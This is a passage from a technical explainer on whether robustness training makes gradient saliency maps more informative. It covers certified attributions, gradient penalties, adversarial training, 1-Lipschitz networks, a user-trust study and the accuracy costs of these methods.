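Wicker and colleagues also changed some of the labels in the financial data so that networks would learn to rely on a sensitive feature. With their training method, that feature's share of the total gradient revealed the bias much more clearly than with other methods. This is evidence that the certified gradients were informative as well as stable, although the researchers warn that the test can't replace a proper fairness evaluation.

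The method has only worked on fairly small networks. It does not handle some common types of layer, and for large image networks the ranges become too wide to be useful. Its guarantee covered weight changes of up to 2.5%, and some network with larger changes will always have a misleading gradient.

Smoothing can also guarantee that nearby inputs get similar explanations, without tracking every unit. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) averages an explanation over a ball around the input. The balls around two nearby inputs overlap, and only the parts that don't overlap can make the averages differ, which gives a lower limit on the cosine similarity of the two averaged maps. When there are many features, the overlap shrinks quickly as the inputs move apart. For images with 3,072 numbers, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share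 only about 0.6% of their volume, so the guarantee is useful only for much smaller changes. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses smoothing to certify individual pixels instead of the whole map. As of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still list tight bounds on the change in an attribution map as an open problem.

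## Do gradients explain more when training keeps them small?

Networks trained to have small gradients tend to have clearer saliency maps, but smaller gradients alone don't make a map more informative. Scaling down all the logits shortens every gradient without changing its direction, so the ranking of features stays the same. Training can change the ranking only by changing the sizes of the slopes relative to each other.

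### A penalty on the gradient

One approach adds the gradient's squared length to the quantity that training minimises:

loss + λ × (length of the loss's gradient)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Such a penalty can change the gradient's direction even though it treats all features alike. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, and the features are independent with variances of 1 and 0.01. A linear model that minimises the squared error has slopes of 1 and 1. If we add λ times the sum of the squared slopes, the best slope for a feature with variance v becomes v/(v + λ). With λ = 0.1, the slopes are 0.91 and 0.09, so x₁ is now ten times as important as x₂ by gradient magnitude. The penalty shrinks the slope for x₂ more because the model loses little accuracy without x₂. If the two variances were equal, both slopes would shrink by the same factor.

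Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, used a gradient penalty to test whether more robust networks have gradients that look more like the image. They measured the resemblance by

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖,

where x is the image and g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit. For a linear model with no constant term, the alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary, so greater robustness means greater alignment. A constant term breaks this link. For 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 at the point (4, 2), the alignment is 20/5 = 4 but the distance is 2.

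The researchers trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven penalty strengths. They attacked 1,000 images per network to estimate the distance to the boundary. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance. On the digits, it rose and then levelled off.

Within a single network, images farther from the decision boundary had clearly higher alignment on the digits, but distance and alignment had no visible correlation on ImageNet. A photograph that is hard to attack therefore doesn't necessarily have a clearer map. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes ImageNet networks more linear, and so closer to the case where alignment and distance are equal.

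High alignment between gradient and image is weak evidence of a good explanation. Alignment is greatest when the gradient is proportional to the image, and a map of that gradient would mark a bright background more strongly than a dark object. The measure also ignores the sign of the dot product of image and gradient, which on ImageNet was negative about as often as positive.

### Adversarial training

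Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, and trains the network on the changed image. If the same limit applies to each feature separately, the most harmful change to a linear model's input has an effect proportional to the sum of the absolute slopes, so training favours a small sum. If the limit is on the length of the whole change, the effect is proportional to the gradient's length, so training favours a short gradient.

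These two penalties affect the gradient's direction differently. Suppose two independent features vary equally, and the slopes that minimise the squared error are 3 and 0.4. A penalty on the sum of absolute slopes subtracts the same amount from each and stops at zero, so subtracting 0.5 gives 2.5 and 0. A penalty on the gradient's length multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so halving them gives 1.5 and 0.2. Only the first penalty makes the gradient sparser, meaning that fewer features account for most of its total.

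Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They study a close relative of adversarial training as the amount of data and the number of units grow and the attacks shrink. They prove that, among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, this training selects one that minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity.

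They also tested deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As the permitted change per pixel grew, more of the slopes fell below fixed thresholds, which would also happen if every slope shrank equally. But the Hoyer index, a measure of sparsity that doesn't depend on scale, rose too. It did not rise when they limited the length of the change instead of the change per pixel, which matches the linear example.

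### Layers that cannot stretch their input

A third approach builds the network from layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. In an October 2026 review of such networks, Brau and colleagues describe three ways to build the layers. Training can penalise weight matrices that stretch their input, a formula can convert any matrix into one that doesn't, or the optimiser can move only among permitted matrices. The penalty enforces the limit only approximately.

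Many Lipschitz-constrained networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They often replace ReLU units with units that sort small groups of values. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its length as it passes backward through these units, whereas an inactive ReLU unit sets its part of the gradient to zero.

Limiting the gradient's size does not necessarily change its direction, since scaling down the logits is enough to meet the limit. The direction depends on what the network learns under the limit.

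Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use a loss from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. For a network f that should be positive on class A and negative on class B, the loss is

(average of f on B) − (average of f on A) + λ × average of max(0, m − yf),

where y is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and m is the lead the network should reach. The first two terms reward a large gap between the classes. Since f can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance, it has to rise along the routes that connect them.

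For example, let class A contain the points (3, 0) and (3, 4), and class B the points (0, 0) and (0, 4). The plan with the shortest total distance moves each point of A to the point of B at the same height, a distance of 3. The averages of the function f = x₁ − 1.5 over A and B differ by 3, the largest possible gap. Its gradient is (1, 0), so x₂ gets no importance.

Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient of an ideal solution points along the transport plan at almost every input. If the plan pairs x with z, then f(x) − f(z) equals the distance between them. The gradient's length is at most 1, so f can rise by that much only if it rises at a rate of 1 all along the line from z to x. The gradient must therefore point along that line.

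If the classes don't overlap and m is small enough, the same gradient also points away from the nearest boundary point, which is |f(x)| away from x. In the example, f is 1.5 at (3, 0), and the nearest boundary point is (1.5, 0). A trained network only approximates the ideal solution, so how much its maps improve has to be measured by experiment.

The table compares the plain saliency maps of standard networks with those of 1-Lipschitz networks. Fidelity is the correlation between the total importance of a set of pixels and how much the score falls when noise replaces them. Instability is one minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby inputs, so lower values are better. Neither measure depends on the gradient's scale.

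| Task | Fidelity, standard | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, standard | Instability, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Moustaches in photographs of faces | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Fidelity rose in all four cases, though barely for cats and dogs, and a correlation of 0.24 is still modest. An improvement makes sense if the constrained networks' gradients change more slowly, because the first-order approximation then holds over longer steps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also reports that almost every attribution method tested gave more consistent explanations for 1-Lipschitz networks than for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

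Serrurier and colleagues conclude that their networks' plain maps are so close to SmoothGrad maps that averaging over noisy copies of the input is unnecessary. Their ImageNet results don't fit this conclusion, since SmoothGrad's fidelity there was 0.001, compared with 0.240 for the plain map. The difference may be partly because only their SmoothGrad maps keep the signs of the slopes.

They also compared the maps with ClickMe, a collection of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs on which people had marked the important parts. The 1-Lipschitz networks' maps matched the human markings better than the maps from more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to match them. The researchers take this as a sign that their networks rely less on spurious cues. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test which cues the networks use.

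### Why do the maps get clearer?

One explanation is that the decision boundaries become smoother. Lunk and colleagues trained networks on two-dimensional data that left the best boundary undetermined in a central strip. The standard network's boundary wiggled to fit individual training points, while the adversarially trained network's boundary was shorter, with long stretches parallel to the axes. Near a wiggly boundary, the gradient may point towards the nearest wiggle rather than the other class. The closer match between robust networks' gradients and their boundary normals, described earlier, fits this account.

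A second explanation is that the network stops using brittle features, which help predict the label but can reverse after a tiny change to the input. In the penalty example, x₂ is brittle because it rarely moves far from its average. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018) argues that human vision also depends on robust features, so a network that uses them will have more human-like maps. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) similarly suggests that robust networks capture visual concepts instead of statistical clues in the pixels. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reviews one piece of evidence for this explanation. Altering an image until a robust network classifies it as a dog tends to add visible dog-like features, while doing the same with a standard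 network adds what looks like noise.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju propose a third explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Slopes at right angles to the directions in which the data vary don't affect the ordinary loss, so a penalty can remove them without raising it. Shrinking the slopes along directions in which the data do vary raises the loss, because the network needs them to tell the classes apart. In the penalty example, if x₂ never varied in the data, any positive λ would reduce its slope to zero.

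To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, random noise and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate the directions in which photographs vary. Then they moved images by a fixed amount, either along those directions or at right angles to them.

Networks with little or no such training reacted more to changes at right angles to the data than to changes along it. Stronger training steadily reduced the reaction to changes at right angles, while the reaction to changes along the data stayed roughly constant. Past a certain strength, the reaction to changes along the data fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

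The researchers also used an image generator to find the direction that makes each image more typical of its class, and compared the gradient with that direction. The two were most similar at a middle strength of training, and less similar when training was weaker or stronger. Keeping gradients as small as possible therefore does not give the clearest maps.

These results somewhat favour the third explanation. If clearer maps came only from giving up brittle but useful features, accuracy should have fallen as the maps improved, but the networks with the best maps were still accurate. Smoother boundaries alone don't explain why the maps got worse again under very strong training. Clearer maps don't require sparse gradients, since these networks were trained against attacks limited in length, and such training didn't make gradients sparser in the tests by Lunk and colleagues.

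The explanations overlap, though, because a feature that varies very little, like x₂, is brittle and also lies almost at right angles to the data. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training works this way.

### Do people trust the right network?

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a small change to the network. After the first block of layers, they blurred each channel's output, mixed the blurred channels and added the result to the original output. They hoped smoother internal signals would make the gradient change less abruptly.

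The table gives their results for the plain gradient. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 when all slopes are equally large and close to 1 when one pixel accounts for the whole total. The deletion score measures how much the network's performance falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. ImageNette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Deletion score |
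|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

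Adversarial training also made the maps more stable when the researchers added noise to the image, and blurring helped further. A second stability measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training worsened this measure, and blurring only partly reversed the effect. Halving every logit would double the ratio without affecting the map's ranking, so the worse result may only reflect the smaller responses of robust networks.

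Bhusal and colleagues then showed maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network each map came from. They gave each map two ratings from 1 to 5, one for whether it was sufficient to understand the decision and one for whether it made them trust the classification.

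| Training | Sufficient | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students trusted the robust networks about one point more, although these made roughly twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Deletion scores for these two data sets hardly differed between the networks, so the maps' appearance seems to have mattered more than how well they identified important pixels. The study is good evidence that people prefer these maps, but it also shows that a clear map can lead people to trust the less accurate network.

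Better evidence suggests that robust networks' maps are more informative as well as clearer. They mostly scored higher on DiffROAR than standard networks' maps, and on BlockMNIST they marked only the digit. But such a map explains the robust network, not the standard one it replaces. Suppose a hospital's existing model relies on faint scanner noise, and adversarial training produces a new model that ignores the noise. The new model's map would correctly show only tissue, so someone who used it to check the old model would miss that model's reliance on noise.

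Serrurier and colleagues' moustache detectors show how different two such networks can be. The standard network found 47% of the moustaches and wrongly reported one on 1% of the faces without one. The 1-Lipschitz network found 86% but wrongly reported one on 24%. The 1-Lipschitz network's map may be more faithful, but it explains a detector that makes very different mistakes.

### The cost in accuracy

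The 1-Lipschitz networks of Serrurier and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard networks on Fashion MNIST, at about 88.5%. They reached 96% on cats and dogs, compared with 98% for standard networks, and 67% on ImageNet, compared with 75%. Doubling the number of parameters raised the ImageNet figure to 70%. Training took three to six times as long, but running the trained network took about the same computation as running a standard one.

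The accuracy lost to adversarial training depends on how large an input change the network has to withstand. Lunk and colleagues found that training with small limits on that change made gradients sparser and left accuracy about the same. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues let each pixel change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about three times the limit Lunk and colleagues used to test robustness. This larger limit may explain much of the ten-point drop in accuracy. The 25-point drop Bhusal and colleagues found on ImageNette is harder to explain, because the limit there was only 1/255 of the brightness range.

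In principle, a Lipschitz constant of 1 needn't reduce accuracy, because dividing an ordinary network's logits by its Lipschitz constant leaves every decision unchanged. Accuracy falls because the network is trained to keep inputs far from the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues describe a temperature setting in the training loss that increases the share of images guaranteed to be far from the boundary, but lowers ordinary accuracy.

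More training data improves robustness, with diminishing returns. According to the review, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee against changes of a given size. For adversarial training, which gives no guarantee, the best CIFAR-10 result was 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images. In one projection, this accuracy peaks at about 90%, which would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

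The evidence also comes almost entirely from image classifiers. Ordinary attention layers, which are used in the transformers behind modern language models, have no global Lipschitz constant. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with guaranteed distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.
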